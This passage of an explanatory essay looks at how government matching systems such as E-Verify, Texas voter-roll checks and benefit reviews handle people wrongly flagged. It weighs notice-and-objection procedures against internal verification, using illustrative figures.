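Leaving people to object is cheap, and they can supply facts that an internal check would miss. Martin knew why the two pay records differed, but examining the records would not have revealed the reason. Relying on objections also suits very large systems. The National Immigration Forum projects about 718,000 mismatches a year under a compulsory E-Verify, and investigating each one thoroughly would take a large staff.

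But an objection protects someone only if the notice arrives, the person replies in time and the agency accepts the answer. If, for illustration, those things happen 90%, 70% and 95% of the time, 40 of every 100 wrongly flagged people would still receive a wrong decision. Under the earlier model, an agency that checked every case and caught 80% of its errors would reduce that number to 20. Doing both would reduce it to eight, provided the people its checks missed were as easy to reach as everyone else. They may well be harder to reach, because a file with an old immigration status or the wrong wages may also have an old address.

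If a flagged person doesn't answer a notice, that is only weak evidence against them. In Westat's older estimate, five of every eight eligible workers whom E-Verify wrongly flagged failed to clear themselves. Even if all flagged ineligible workers failed, they would be only 1.6 times as likely to fail as flagged eligible workers. An agency that was unsure before it sent the notice should be nearly as unsure if the deadline passes without a reply.

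Most of the people who lose out either did not receive the notice or could not act on it. They include workers whose employers said nothing, former claimants who had moved, and citizens who could not find their papers within 30 days. A longer deadline would help the last group but not workers who never heard about the mismatch. It would help more if the government notified workers directly and sent notices by more than one route.

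Verification need not take much work when flags are rare. Texas has 254 counties, so its 2,724 flags came to about 11 per county, and one search of the state's own licence records could have cleared many of them before anyone wrote a letter. Leaving a noncitizen on the roll for a few more weeks also does little damage between elections. Delay is a bigger problem for benefits, because every week of checking may mean another payment that the agency cannot recover. The agency could reasonably suspend a large, doubtful payment sooner than it could make a finding of fraud, since it can pay the money later, while a fraud finding brings penalties and possibly prosecution.
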